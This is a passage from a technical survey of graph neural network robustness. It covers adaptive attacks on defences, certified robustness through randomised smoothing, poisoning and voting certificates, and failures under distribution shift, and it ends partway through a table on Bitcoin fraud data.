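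The limit per node is quite strict. It allows changes to half of a node's links, rounded down, so an attacker can't change the link of a node that has only one. The last column of the table is therefore an important check, and the trained GPRGNN still leads by eight points there.

These results concern evasion. Adversarial training needs a clean graph to start from. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out of their study partly because, if someone has already poisoned the graph, training the model to be stable around that graph could reinforce the attack.

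### Robust unbiased aggregation

The Soft Median and some similar designs did better than other defences under adaptive attack, but they too failed at large budgets. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, traced this to a bias that such methods share. A median limits how far one outlier can move the result, but every outlier still moves it a little. The median of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2. Adding one false value of $-100$ lowers it to 1.5, a second lowers it to 1, and a third to 0.5.

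Their defence, RUNG, gives an edge no weight at all if its ends differ too much. If $y$ is the distance between the two representations, adjusted for the number of links at each node, the edge has weight

$$w = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an edge has a weight of 1.5 at $y = 0.5$, 0.5 at $y = 1$, and 0 at $y \ge 2$. RUNG recalculates these weights and mixes in the node's own features in each of its ten layers.

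This is also a filter, and an attacker can search for edges that pass it. But RUNG filters on the same quantities that it averages, so an edge that passes joins similar representations and can't move the average very far. When Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG adaptively, the attack switched to edges between similar nodes and did much less damage.

The table shows accuracy on Cora ML under adaptive evasion attacks using PGD. The budget for attacks on single nodes is relative to the target's number of links.

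| Model | Single nodes: clean | 50% of links | 100% | 200% | Whole test set: clean | 10% of edges | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| GCN | 82.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 69.6% | 48.4% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 49.1% |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 51.3% |
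| GRAND | 84.0% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 70.7% | 51.9% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 30.7% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 51.0% |
| Soft Median | 80.0% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.7% | 85.0% | 75.5% | 58.1% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 84.6% | 75.7% | 65.1% |

RUNG is the only defence here that stays close to the MLP under the heaviest attacks. It doesn't clearly beat the MLP there, and it is slightly behind when single nodes are attacked with a budget of 100% or more, although single-node results vary by six to ten points between splits. Its advantage is that it keeps most of the benefit of the links in an unaltered graph and loses little under attack.

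RUNG's lead is small at moderate attack budgets, and it is level with the Soft Median when 10% of edges are changed. Its large gains come when the attacker can change at least as many links as the target node has, but the correct prediction may also change under such an attack. Hou and colleagues also designed the attacks on their own defence, and most of their experiments used homophilous graphs.

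They tested some other recent defences in the same way. HANG, a 2024 design based on differential equations, scored 39.5% on single nodes with a budget of 100% and 5.6% with a budget of 200%. NoisyGNN, also from 2024, scored 36.1% and 4.1% at the same budgets.

### Disentangled learning and diffusion models

Some newer defences still come with little evidence about adaptive attacks. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits each node's representation into three parts so that a false neighbour affects only some of them. In each part, it ignores neighbours whose similarity to the node is unusually high or low for its neighbourhood. It also learns a sphere for each class and does not classify nodes that fall outside all of them.

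The GJDNet paper tests its defence against Min-Max, which attacks the whole graph, as well as Nettack and random changes, but describes no attack designed specifically against GJDNet. With 25% of edges changed by Min-Max, GJDNet scored 77.7% on Cora and a GCN scored 73.9%. On Pubmed, GJDNet scored 68.0% and an older defence, SimPGCN, scored 77.1%.

The attack seems weak. It lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by only about nine points, while Metattack at the same rate reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 47.5% in *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). An adaptive attacker could also look for neighbours of ordinary similarity that keep the target inside the wrong sphere. GJDNet may withstand that, but we can't tell from these tests.

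Other recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. GDDM and DiffSP use them to clean an altered graph. RGDM instead leaves the altered graph as it is, including its false edges, and adds artificial nodes with labels and links to give a GNN more and cleaner training examples. On Citeseer, it added 785 edges, which reduced the share of altered edges from 25% to about 20.6%.

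Wang and colleagues did test RGDM against an adaptive attacker, who knew the whole method and could also alter links to the artificial nodes. The stronger of two versions of the attack also calculated gradients through the step that selects edges. The table shows accuracy under Metattack with a budget of 25% of the original edges. SG-GSR is an existing robust GNN.

| Graph | SG-GSR, standard attack | With RGDM, standard attack | SG-GSR, adaptive attack | With RGDM, adaptive attack |
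|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 76.9% |
| Citeseer | 72.7% | 75.3% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| PolBlogs | 87.8% | 88.8% | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| Pubmed | 87.2% | 88.6% | 84.6% | 86.3% |

RGDM kept its gain of about two to three points in the test, but most of the robustness comes from SG-GSR, and the test used only one family of attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues often did more damage by applying PGD to the meta-gradients than with Metattack's greedy search. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish immunity to other adaptive attacks.

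### Does a real attacker know the defence?

Defences against altered graphs are usually only partly effective. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about a model and its data, so attacks designed for another model also matter for security. Simple defences can work well against attackers with such limited knowledge. In a 2026 benchmark of 453,000 experiments, which deliberately assumes that attackers don't know the defence, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard reduced the success rate of one-edge Nettack evasion attacks from 29.6% to 6.8% on Cora and from 28.1% to 4.7% on Citeseer.

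They also saw only marginal differences when PR-BCD had access to the defended model instead of a surrogate. But they didn't tailor the attack to how each defence works, and that kind of tailoring is what broke SVD-GCN.

A defence that relies on the attacker not knowing about it is worth having if it reduces accuracy only slightly, but its owner can't tell how long it will keep working. Popular defences are public, and some can be bypassed quickly. An attacker may not need to know which defence is in use, since graph changes designed to defeat Pro-GNN also considerably damaged other defended models. A fraudster who can open many accounts could try different links and see which ones work.

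For a system that faces persistent attackers, it is safer to plan around accuracy under an adaptive attack. Ruling out a stronger attack requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a prediction.

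## What can be proved about a graph model's robustness?

A certificate might guarantee, for example, that a model will still classify a certain paper as Physics no matter which three of the graph's links someone deletes. The proof covers every attack within that budget of three deletions, including adaptive attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't apply to larger budgets or other kinds of change, and it doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. The certified ratio also counts certified predictions that are wrong. Certificates apply to individual predictions, unlike the coverage guarantees of conformal prediction, which apply to error rates over many predictions.

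### Upper and lower bounds

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of nodes it would still classify correctly after the worst change within the budget. An attack gives an upper bound on this figure, because a better search might do more damage. A certificate gives a lower bound, because most proof methods simplify the problem in the attacker's favour and so miss some nodes that no attack could change:

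$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) show how far apart the bounds can be. Their attacker may flip 20% of the training labels in a two-class version of Cora-ML. When they checked each node separately, they couldn't certify any predictions, which gives a lower bound of 0%. They also calculated the set of flips that changes the most predictions overall, and it left more than 40% of predictions unchanged for each GNN they plotted. No attack within this limit can change more predictions, so the upper bound is the true figure, and checking nodes separately missed all of it. Both figures are certified ratios, and the second comes from samples of 50 test nodes.

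Exact methods, such as the second one, find the true worst case, so the two bounds are equal, but these methods are usually too slow for large graphs. With inexact methods, one model can look more robust than another only because the proof is tighter for it.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the GNN at all. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, make many randomly altered copies of the graph, classify the node in each copy, and take the majority vote:

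$$g(G) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(\phi(G)) = c\big]$$

Here $f$ is any GNN, $\phi(G)$ is a randomized copy of the graph $G$, and $g$ is the smoothed model. The certificate applies to $g$, not to $f$.

Suppose each copy is made by flipping each pair of nodes with probability 0.2, removing the edge if there is one and adding one if there isn't. If an attacker changes one pair, that pair has its original value in 80% of the copies made from the original graph but only 20% of those made from the altered graph. The other pairs behave the same way in both. Any particular copy is therefore at most four times as likely to come from the altered graph as from the original, so the votes for other classes can grow at most fourfold.

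If a class has 95% of the votes, the other classes share 5%. The attack can raise that to 20% at most, so the class keeps at least 80% and the prediction has a certificate. If the class has 85%, the others can rise from 15% to 60%. The class may then fall to 40%, and there is no certificate. For a flip probability $p$ below one half, the general rule for one changed pair is

$$\text{share after} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,\big(1 - \text{share before}\big)$$

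With $p = 0.2$, a class needs more than 87.5% of the votes to be safe from one change and about 96.9% to be safe from two. More random flipping makes the proof stronger. With $p = 0.01$, a single change could increase the votes for other classes 99-fold, so a class would need about 99.5% of the votes to withstand it.

The fall from 85% to 40% is the worst case among all models that produce the same votes, and the actual GNN might lose far fewer votes. Because the method uses only the votes, it works for any GNN and also for whole-graph predictions, but it can't account for anything that makes a particular GNN stable.

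Nobody can classify every possible copy, so Bojchevski and colleagues estimated the vote shares from a million random copies and used a cautious lower limit. Their certificates hold with 99% confidence. Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

### Why adding and deleting edges need separate probabilities

Flipping every pair of nodes with the same probability works poorly on a sparse graph. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, and almost all pairs are unconnected, so even a flip probability of 1% would give each node about 28 random new neighbours, compared with an average of about six real ones. The votes would then mostly reflect noise. A much lower probability would preserve the graph, but the proof would cover almost no changes to it.

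Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use one probability for adding edges, $p_+$, and another for deleting them, $p_-$. In one experiment on Cora-ML, they set $p_+ = 0.00002$ and $p_- = 0.4$, so each copy loses on average about 3,200 of the graph's 7,981 edges and gains about 80 false ones.

This choice helps much more against deletions than against additions. By the same reasoning as before, one deleted edge can multiply the votes for other classes by at most $(1-p_+)/p_-$, or about 2.5, so a class with 99.9% of the votes can withstand six deletions. One added edge can multiply the other votes by up to $(1-p_-)/p_+$, or 30,000, so the vote has to be almost unanimous to guarantee that even one addition won't change the prediction.

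Node features are also sparse, since most words don't appear in most papers. The table shows how many feature changes the certificates covered for a GCN, averaged over nodes. The attacker can make the changes anywhere in the graph.

| Chance of adding a feature | Chance of deleting a feature | Deletions covered | Additions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 60% | 10.0 | 3.4 |
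| 1% | 80% | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| 0% | 80% | 18.7 | 2.1 |

Smoothing reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points in the main feature experiments. Altering edges reduced it more. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the graph's structure.

They also suggest using certificates against deletion after a graph has been damaged. If an attacker has added three false edges, deleting those edges recovers the clean graph. A certificate for three deletions then proves that the model gives the same prediction on the clean graph as on the attacked one, even though nobody knows which edges are false.

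### One budget for many nodes

The simplest way to certify a whole test set is to check each node separately and count the successes. But this lets the attacker use a different altered graph for each node, even though all the predictions come from the same graph.

Suppose that 100 nodes each have a certificate for two changes, that their neighbourhoods don't overlap, and that the attacker can make ten changes in total. Taken separately, the certificates don't guarantee any node's prediction, because each covers only two changes. But the attacker needs at least three changes in a node's neighbourhood to alter its prediction, so ten changes can alter at most three predictions. At least 97 predictions will stay the same, although we can't say in advance which ones.

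Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, turn this reasoning into an optimisation problem. For changes to features, the attacker's best result is at most

$$\max_{b,\,t}\; \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in R(n)} b_m \ge p_n t_n \;\text{ for every } n, \qquad \sum_m b_m \le \Delta$$

Here $b_m$ is the number of changes at node $m$, and $R(n)$ is the set of nodes that can influence the prediction for node $n$. The number $p_n$ is the smallest budget that $n$'s own certificate doesn't cover, $t_n$ is 1 if the attacker may have changed $n$'s prediction and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta$ is the shared budget. To solve the problem quickly, Schuchardt and colleagues let $t_n$ and $b_m$ take fractional values. This only gives the attacker more freedom, so the guarantee remains valid.

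For a smoothed GCN on Citeseer, the improved proof raised the average number of certifiable feature deletions across the graph from 7 to 352. On Cora-ML, when the attacker could delete both features and edges, it guaranteed at least half of the predictions against up to 39 feature deletions, compared with 6 for separate certificates. Only the proof changed, so the GCN was no more robust than before.

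The collective certificate's advantage depends on each change affecting only nearby nodes. In a two-layer GNN, an attacker who can add edges can bring any node within reach of any other, which removes that advantage. Schuchardt and colleagues' argument that added edges matter less in practice is hard to accept. Nearly all the successful Nettack attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined added an edge, and Bojchevski and colleagues say that adding edges is often easier for an attacker than removing them.

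### Proofs that include training

The certificates so far assume a fixed model. A proof against poisoning has to cover every model that training on the altered data could produce. Two papers from 2024 do this by replacing the neural network with a simpler model that behaves identically when the network's layers have infinitely many units.

The replacement relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one node changes the model's output for another:

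$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_i,\; \nabla_\theta f_j \rangle\big]$$

where $f_i$ is the output for node $i$ and the average is over the random starting weights. With a suitable loss function, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions after training as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that uses $Q$ to measure similarity. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction for a test node $t$ is the sign of

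$$\sum_i y_i\, \alpha_i\, Q_{ti}$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training node $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives it. A fixed set of equations and inequalities describes the best weights, so these conditions can stand in for the training run inside the attacker's problem. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly if it is small enough. If no permitted change can reverse the sign, the prediction has a certificate.

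*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to poisoned features. Altered features change the kernel, so the paper calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each entry in $Q$ and lets the entries vary independently within those limits. The certificate is inexact because a real attacker can't push every entry to its limit at once. Its bound was close to the bound from an actual attack for small changes, but the gap was wider for large ones.

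The main tests used two-class versions of Cora-ML and of WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, with only ten training labels per class. The method could certify some correct predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter the features of every labelled node. In that test, every GNN had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignores the graph. The method also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test node, but it doesn't cover changes to edges.

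### Exact certificates for wrong labels

Wrong labels are easier to handle because they don't affect the kernel, so Sabanayagam and colleagues could rewrite the problem without approximation. This makes their certificates exact for infinitely wide networks. The table shows the share of a GCN's predictions that are guaranteed not to change when the same permitted set of label flips is used for all test nodes.

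| Labels flipped | Two-class Cora-ML | Two-class Citeseer | CSBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.4% | 65.6% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 55.6% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| 15% | 46.8% | 41.6% | 48.0% |

The Cora-ML version has only 20 training labels, so the rows correspond to one, two and three wrong labels. Two well-chosen wrong labels can change 44% of the predictions. For a rough comparison, in the NoisyGL benchmark, random errors in 10% of the labels lowered a GCN's accuracy on the full Cora graph by about two percentage points.

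More flips don't always do much more harm. For two of the GNNs on Cora-ML, the certified ratio fell by more than 25 points when the budget rose from 5% to 10%, but by only 0.8 points between 20% and 25%. Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why. They also found that the most robust architecture differed from one dataset to another, so we can't conclude from these results that any one GNN is generally safer.

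The calculation time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, which limits the method to graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. The certificate is also limited by its assumption that the network is infinitely wide. With high probability, the gap between a finite network's outputs and those of the support vector machine shrinks in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer. Increasing $w$ from 64 to 10,000 reduces this expression less than sixfold, so for a GNN of ordinary size, the certificate is closer to a well-founded estimate than a proof.

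### Voting over parts of the training data

A third way to certify against poisoning works for networks of any width. It splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. If each wrong label can end up in only one part, it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 80 models vote on a node, with 60 votes for class A, 19 for B and one for C. If 20 wrong labels switch 20 votes from A to B, A still wins by 40 to 39, so the prediction is certified against 20 wrong labels. In general, the certificate covers about half of the winner's lead, so with $k$ models it can never cover more than $k/2$ changes.

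Splitting the training data works well for images because there are so many of them. With 50,000 training images and 1,000 parts, an earlier method had a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 wrong labels. Graphs have far less data to divide. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that splitting Cora-ML's 843 training labels into 80 parts left about ten labels per model and reduced accuracy to around 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN. Splitting the edges into more than 50 parts left each part with almost no edges.

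The solution is to let each model fill in its own part of the data. For labels, the method first spreads the known labels along the edges, then trains a GNN and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. For edges, it trains a GNN on the few that remain and links the nodes that the GNN most confidently puts in the same class. Each model uses no potentially altered data from outside its own part, so one poisoned label or edge still affects only one vote. The features determine which part each label or edge goes into, and the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the features.

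In a comparison of three types of GNN, accuracy on unaltered data reached about 80% with the labels split, 76% with the edges split and 67% with both split. Guarding against both kinds of poisoning at once therefore clearly lowers accuracy. The combined certificate uses a single budget for wrong labels and altered edges. It gave useful results on PubMed with 200 to 250 parts. The smaller citation graphs allowed only about ten parts, and their certificates hardly covered even one poisoned label or edge.

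On two-class Cora-ML, voting gave about the same certified accuracy as the exact method of Sabanayagam and colleagues. With 5% of labels wrong, voting reached 66.5% and the exact method 68.7%; with 10% wrong, the figures were 36.2% and 32.6%. The voting result at 5% varied by nearly 18 points between runs. The two methods also certify different models, so the figures don't show which proof is tighter.

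For poisoned edges, the baseline is again the MLP. In this study, the MLP scored 74.0% on Cora-ML, less than five points below the ordinary GCN, and 70.4% on Citeseer, where the GCN scored 67.5%. Gosch and colleagues certified accuracy above the MLP's, which an earlier voting method for graphs had failed to do, but on graphs like these the edges can add little accuracy. Their method also depends on homophily. On CSBM graphs, it began to help at $h = 0.6$ and worked well only above 0.7.

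Certifying labels this way is practical on large graphs. On arXiv, for example, each model took about 41 seconds to train. Edge certificates don't scale as well, because the method has to find and add many artificial edges in every part.

It is also unclear how tight these certificates are. Gosch and colleagues poisoned the edges with an attack designed for an ordinary GCN, and it barely affected an ensemble of 800 models. This gives a high upper bound on the ensemble's robustness, but an adaptive attack, designed for the ensemble itself, might lower it. Such an attack would have to account for how the data is split and how hundreds of models train on it, and there is no established way to do that.

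## Why do graph models fail on data from a different source or time?

GNNs often fail on data from another country, laboratory or year because their weights depend on what neighbourhoods looked like in the training graph and how those neighbourhoods related to the labels, and both can change. Such data can differ from the training graph everywhere at once, so it can fall outside robustness certificates, which cover only a limited number of changes to a known graph.

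### Covariate shift, concept shift and their forms on graphs

The distribution of graphs and labels is a product of two factors:

$$P(A, X, Y) = P(A, X)\; P(Y \mid A, X)$$

Covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs, while concept shift changes how labels depend on those inputs. Suppose a model sorts papers by subject. If a new topic becomes popular, the mix of words and citations changes, but a paper with given words and citations still belongs to the same subject, so this is covariate shift. Concept shift occurs if biologists start to cite computer science heavily, because the same citations no longer indicate the same subject. Real data often contain both, although benchmarks such as GOOD test them separately.

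Concept shift is, in principle, a harder problem than covariate shift. A model that had learned the true rule for every possible input would still be right under any covariate shift, but under concept shift no single rule is right for both datasets.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, divide covariate shift on graphs into changes in structure, size and features, and concept shift into changes in how structure or features relate to the labels. The forms that matter most for GNNs are these:

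| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Size (number of nodes) | Training on small molecules, use on proteins |
| Degree (links per node) | Users of a social network gain friends over time |
| Density (share of possible links that exist) | One region's users form a tighter network than another's |
| Homophily (share of links within a class) | Fraudsters stop dealing with each other and deal with honest customers |
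| Position (where the labelled nodes lie) | All the labels come from well-connected accounts |

A graph's size, density and number of links per node rarely change one at a time. In a graph of 100 nodes with ten links each, the density, or share of node pairs that are linked, is about 10%. A graph of 1,000 nodes can't have both the same density and the same number of links per node. If each node still has ten links, the density falls to 1%, and if the density stays at 10%, each node has about 100 links.

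### What a change in homophily does

The two-class CSBM shows how much damage one of these changes can do on its own. Suppose a model averages the feature over a node's $d$ neighbours and predicts the class from the sign of the result, which is the right rule for a homophilous training graph. As shown earlier, averaging shrinks the expected value for a positive-class node from $r$ to $(2h-1)r$. The variance of the average has two parts: $4h(1-h)r^2/d$ from the mix of classes among the neighbours, and $\sigma^2/d$ from the noise in their features. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the accuracy is

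$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(2h-1)\,r\,\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{4h(1-h)\,r^2 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $r = \sigma = 1$ and $d = 10$, this gives:

| Homophily at use | Neighbours only | Node and neighbours | Node's own feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 93% | 95% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 87% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 59% | 84% |
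| 0.4 | 33% | 41% | 84% |

A model trained at $h = 0.8$ gains nine points of accuracy from its neighbours. If homophily falls below about 0.71, using the links lowers accuracy, and at 0.4 the model is wrong two times out of three. The neighbours are still informative at 0.4, since the reverse rule would be right 67% of the time, but the model applies the rule it learned at $h = 0.8$. Extra neighbours therefore make errors more likely, and with 40 of them accuracy at $h = 0.4$ drops to 18%.

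The calculation assumes equal classes, Gaussian features, the same number of neighbours for every node, and neighbours whose classes are independent. The normal approximation has little effect even with ten neighbours, where an exact sum over every possible mix of neighbours gives 92.8% at $h = 0.8$ and 67.6% at $h = 0.6$. Leaving out the node's own feature has a larger effect. The third column shows this with a formula from Bahi for averages that include the node itself, which is closer to what a GCN does.

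The number of classes matters most. With $K$ equal classes, Bahi shows that averaging multiplies the signal by

$$\frac{hK - 1}{K - 1}$$

For two classes, this factor is $2h-1$, which changes sign at $h = 0.5$. For seven classes, as in Cora, it changes sign only at $h = 1/7$. A fall in homophily from 0.8 to 0.4 then cuts the factor from 0.77 to 0.30, which weakens the signal without reversing it. Two-class problems such as fraud detection are the most exposed to a reversal. A frozen model also becomes overconfident as the signal weakens.

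### Unusual nodes within one graph

The same failure can occur within a single graph, because homophily varies from node to node. Suppose two nodes of class A have ten neighbours each, and ignore the feature noise. The first has eight neighbours in A and two in B, so its neighbours' features average $+0.6$. The second has two in A and eight in B, so its average is $-0.6$, the same as for a typical node of class B, even though the two nodes' own features may be identical. If most training nodes resemble the first, the model learns a rule that misclassifies the second.

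Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, found that every real graph they examined contained both homophilous nodes, which share a class with more than half their neighbours, and heterophilous nodes, which don't. On PubMed and the citation graph arXiv, a GCN did better than an MLP overall but worse on nodes that share a class with at most 40% of their neighbours. On heterophilous graphs, the homophilous nodes tended to be harder to classify.

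They then trained models only on nodes of the majority type and tested them on the minority. For comparison, they ran a GCN on a random split with the same numbers of nodes.

| Graph | Majority type | GCN, random split | GCN, tested on minority | MLP, tested on minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Homophilous | 89.2% | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| arXiv | Homophilous | 73.0% | 34.9% | 33.2% |
| Squirrel | Heterophilous | 58.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |
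| Chameleon | Heterophilous | 75.1% | 43.4% | 34.8% |

PubMed fits the explanation well, because ignoring the links recovers 17 points. On the other three graphs the MLP does no better than the GCN, so misleading neighbours can't fully explain the drop. Papers with unusual citations may also have unusual words, for instance. The split is also harsher than normal use, since an ordinary training set would include some minority nodes.

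Mao and colleagues also derived an error bound that grows with the distance between a test node's averaged features and those of the nearest training node, and with the difference in homophily between the two nodes. When they sorted test nodes by the sum of these two quantities, accuracy fell steadily from the fifth with the smallest sums to the fifth with the largest. The trend was less clear when they used either quantity alone.

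A test that seems to be about something else can contain unnoticed differences in homophily. Researchers use Facebook-100, a collection of friendship networks from American universities, to test whether a model trained on some universities works at others. Mao and colleagues found that its training and test sets differed in homophily by 0.36 on average, nearly as much as the drop from 0.8 to 0.4 in the calculation above.

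### Patterns that merely accompany the label

A model can also fail because it relied on something that was correlated with the label in the training data but had no lasting connection with it. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, prove that ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), leads to this in a small linear example. Each node has a numerical label and two features. The label is the neighbourhood average of the first feature, plus noise. The second feature in turn depends on the label. It is the neighbourhood average of the label, plus noise and an offset that varies between environments (sources or periods). For a paper labelled by subject area, the first feature might be its publication venue, which helps determine the subject area, and the second its citation count, which depends on the subject area and the year.

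A model that works everywhere would give the features weights of 1 and 0. If both noise terms have variance 1 and the offset has variance $\sigma_e^2$, ERM gives them

$$\theta_1 = \frac{1+\sigma_e^2}{2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{2+\sigma_e^2}$$

These are the weights for combining two readings of the same quantity, one with error variance 1 and the other with $1+\sigma_e^2$. With $\sigma_e^2 = 1$, the second feature gets a third of the weight, so in a new environment with an offset of 6, every prediction is off by 2. The more alike the training environments are, the smaller $\sigma_e^2$ is and the more the model relies on the wrong feature. More data from the same environments would not correct this.

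To check this on larger models, Wu and colleagues planted such misleading features in Cora and Amazon Photos, using random GNNs to generate both the features and the labels. When they removed these features at prediction time, an ordinary GCN lost much more of its training accuracy than one trained with their own method for handling shift, so the ordinary GCN had been using them.

When a model classifies whole graphs, the misleading pattern can be a subgraph. Suppose a certain chemical group makes molecules active, and its presence or absence predicts activity correctly 90% of the time. Chemists often make many variants of one promising compound, so most active molecules in the training set might also share a core that has nothing to do with the activity. Suppose this core predicts activity correctly 95% of the time in that set. If the two clues are independent within each class and the classes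 are equal in size, the most accurate classifier for the training data predicts from the core alone and scores 95%. In a new laboratory's collection, where the core is equally common among active and inactive molecules, it scores 50%. A classifier that used only the chemical group would still score 90%.

Nothing in the training data indicates that the core is the wrong clue, and message passing combines both clues into one representation. The argument is solid, but the experiments with planted features show only that GNNs can rely on a misleading clue. They don't measure how often real datasets contain one.

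It also assumes that a stable clue to the label exists. Mao and colleagues object that in a graph with both homophilous and heterophilous nodes, there may be no single relation between neighbourhood and label for a model to learn.

### Larger graphs

A GNN can run on a graph of any size, but its weights may suit only the neighbourhoods found in small graphs. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) describes each node by the pattern of surrounding links and features that a GNN of a given depth can detect. Without features, one layer can detect only how many links a node has, and two layers can also detect how many links each neighbour has. Two nodes with the same pattern always get the same output, and a GNN with a few extra layers can give any chosen output to each pattern.

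If every large graph contains a pattern missing from the small ones, some set of weights fits the small graphs perfectly but gives arbitrarily wrong predictions on the large ones. This does not prove that training will find those weights.

A GNN trained to count edges can learn a rule that works only on graphs like those it was trained on. Adding up the number of edges at each node and halving the total gives the right count for any graph. But if the training graphs all average four edges per node, doubling the number of nodes works just as well. On a graph that averages ten edges per node, this second method gives only 40% of the correct count. Yehudai and colleagues proved that, for this task, a one-layer GNN trained on graphs without enough variety learns a wrong solution with probability 1, and that the usual penalties on large weights don't generally lead to the right one.

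They tested more complex tasks by training one GNN to copy another whose weights were random and fixed, which guaranteed that a solution for every graph size existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and a link probability of 0.3 between any two nodes, or about 12 to 15 links per node. The error was almost zero on new graphs of that size, but it rose as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes, where the same probability gives about 45 links per node. When the researchers lowered the probability to keep the number of links per node constant, the models did far better on large graphs. On graphs of 100 nodes, the error was lowest at a probability of 0.15, which gives about 15 links per node. The error therefore rose because nodes had more links, not because the graphs had more nodes. Deeper GNNs did worse because two or three layers distinguish many more patterns, and more of those patterns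 are absent from the training graphs.

The results on real data are less clear. For each of seven collections, the team trained models on the smaller half of the graphs and tested them on the largest tenth. The table also shows how much the local patterns of small and large graphs differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Collection | Difference in patterns | Accuracy on small graphs | Accuracy on large graphs |
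|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social) | 1.00 | 56.5% | 41.1% |
| Twitch (social) | 1.00 | 69.7% | 60.5% |
| IMDB-B (social) | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% |

Accuracy fell on five of the seven collections. The two molecule collections lost nearly ten points although their patterns barely changed, while Proteins lost nothing despite a larger change. Accuracy on the large Deezer graphs was only 41% on a two-class task, which suggests that something else differs in them too, perhaps the mix of classes. Unfamiliar neighbourhoods are clearly one cause of failure on larger graphs, but how much they differ doesn't predict how far accuracy falls.

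Newer results agree that growth alone need not be harmful. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026), a GNN designed for an algorithmic task had no more error on graphs of 1,024 nodes than on graphs of 64, while a standard GNN failed to generalise at all. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) covers a related kind of model, which predicts how networks change over time. When the model was trained on 64 nodes and tested on up to 8,192, its error grew if a few hubs had most of the links, but grew much less if the links were evenly spread. Social and financial networks are therefore difficult, because they usually have hubs.

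### A dark market closes

The best-known real example comes from *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019), which released a graph of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The 234,355 edges show money passing from one transaction to the next. Elliptic labelled 42,019 transactions as licit and 4,545 as illicit, meaning that the sender was a scam, a ransomware group or similar. The rest have no label. Each transaction has 166 features, of which 72 summarise its immediate neighbours.

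The data consist of 49 snapshots about two weeks apart, with no edges between them. Weber and colleagues trained on the first 34 and tested on the last 15. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) with recall (the share of illicit transactions that the model flags). *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) repeated the test with ten runs per model.

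| Model | Uses the edges directly | F1, Weber and colleagues | F1, Maganti |
|---|---|---|---|
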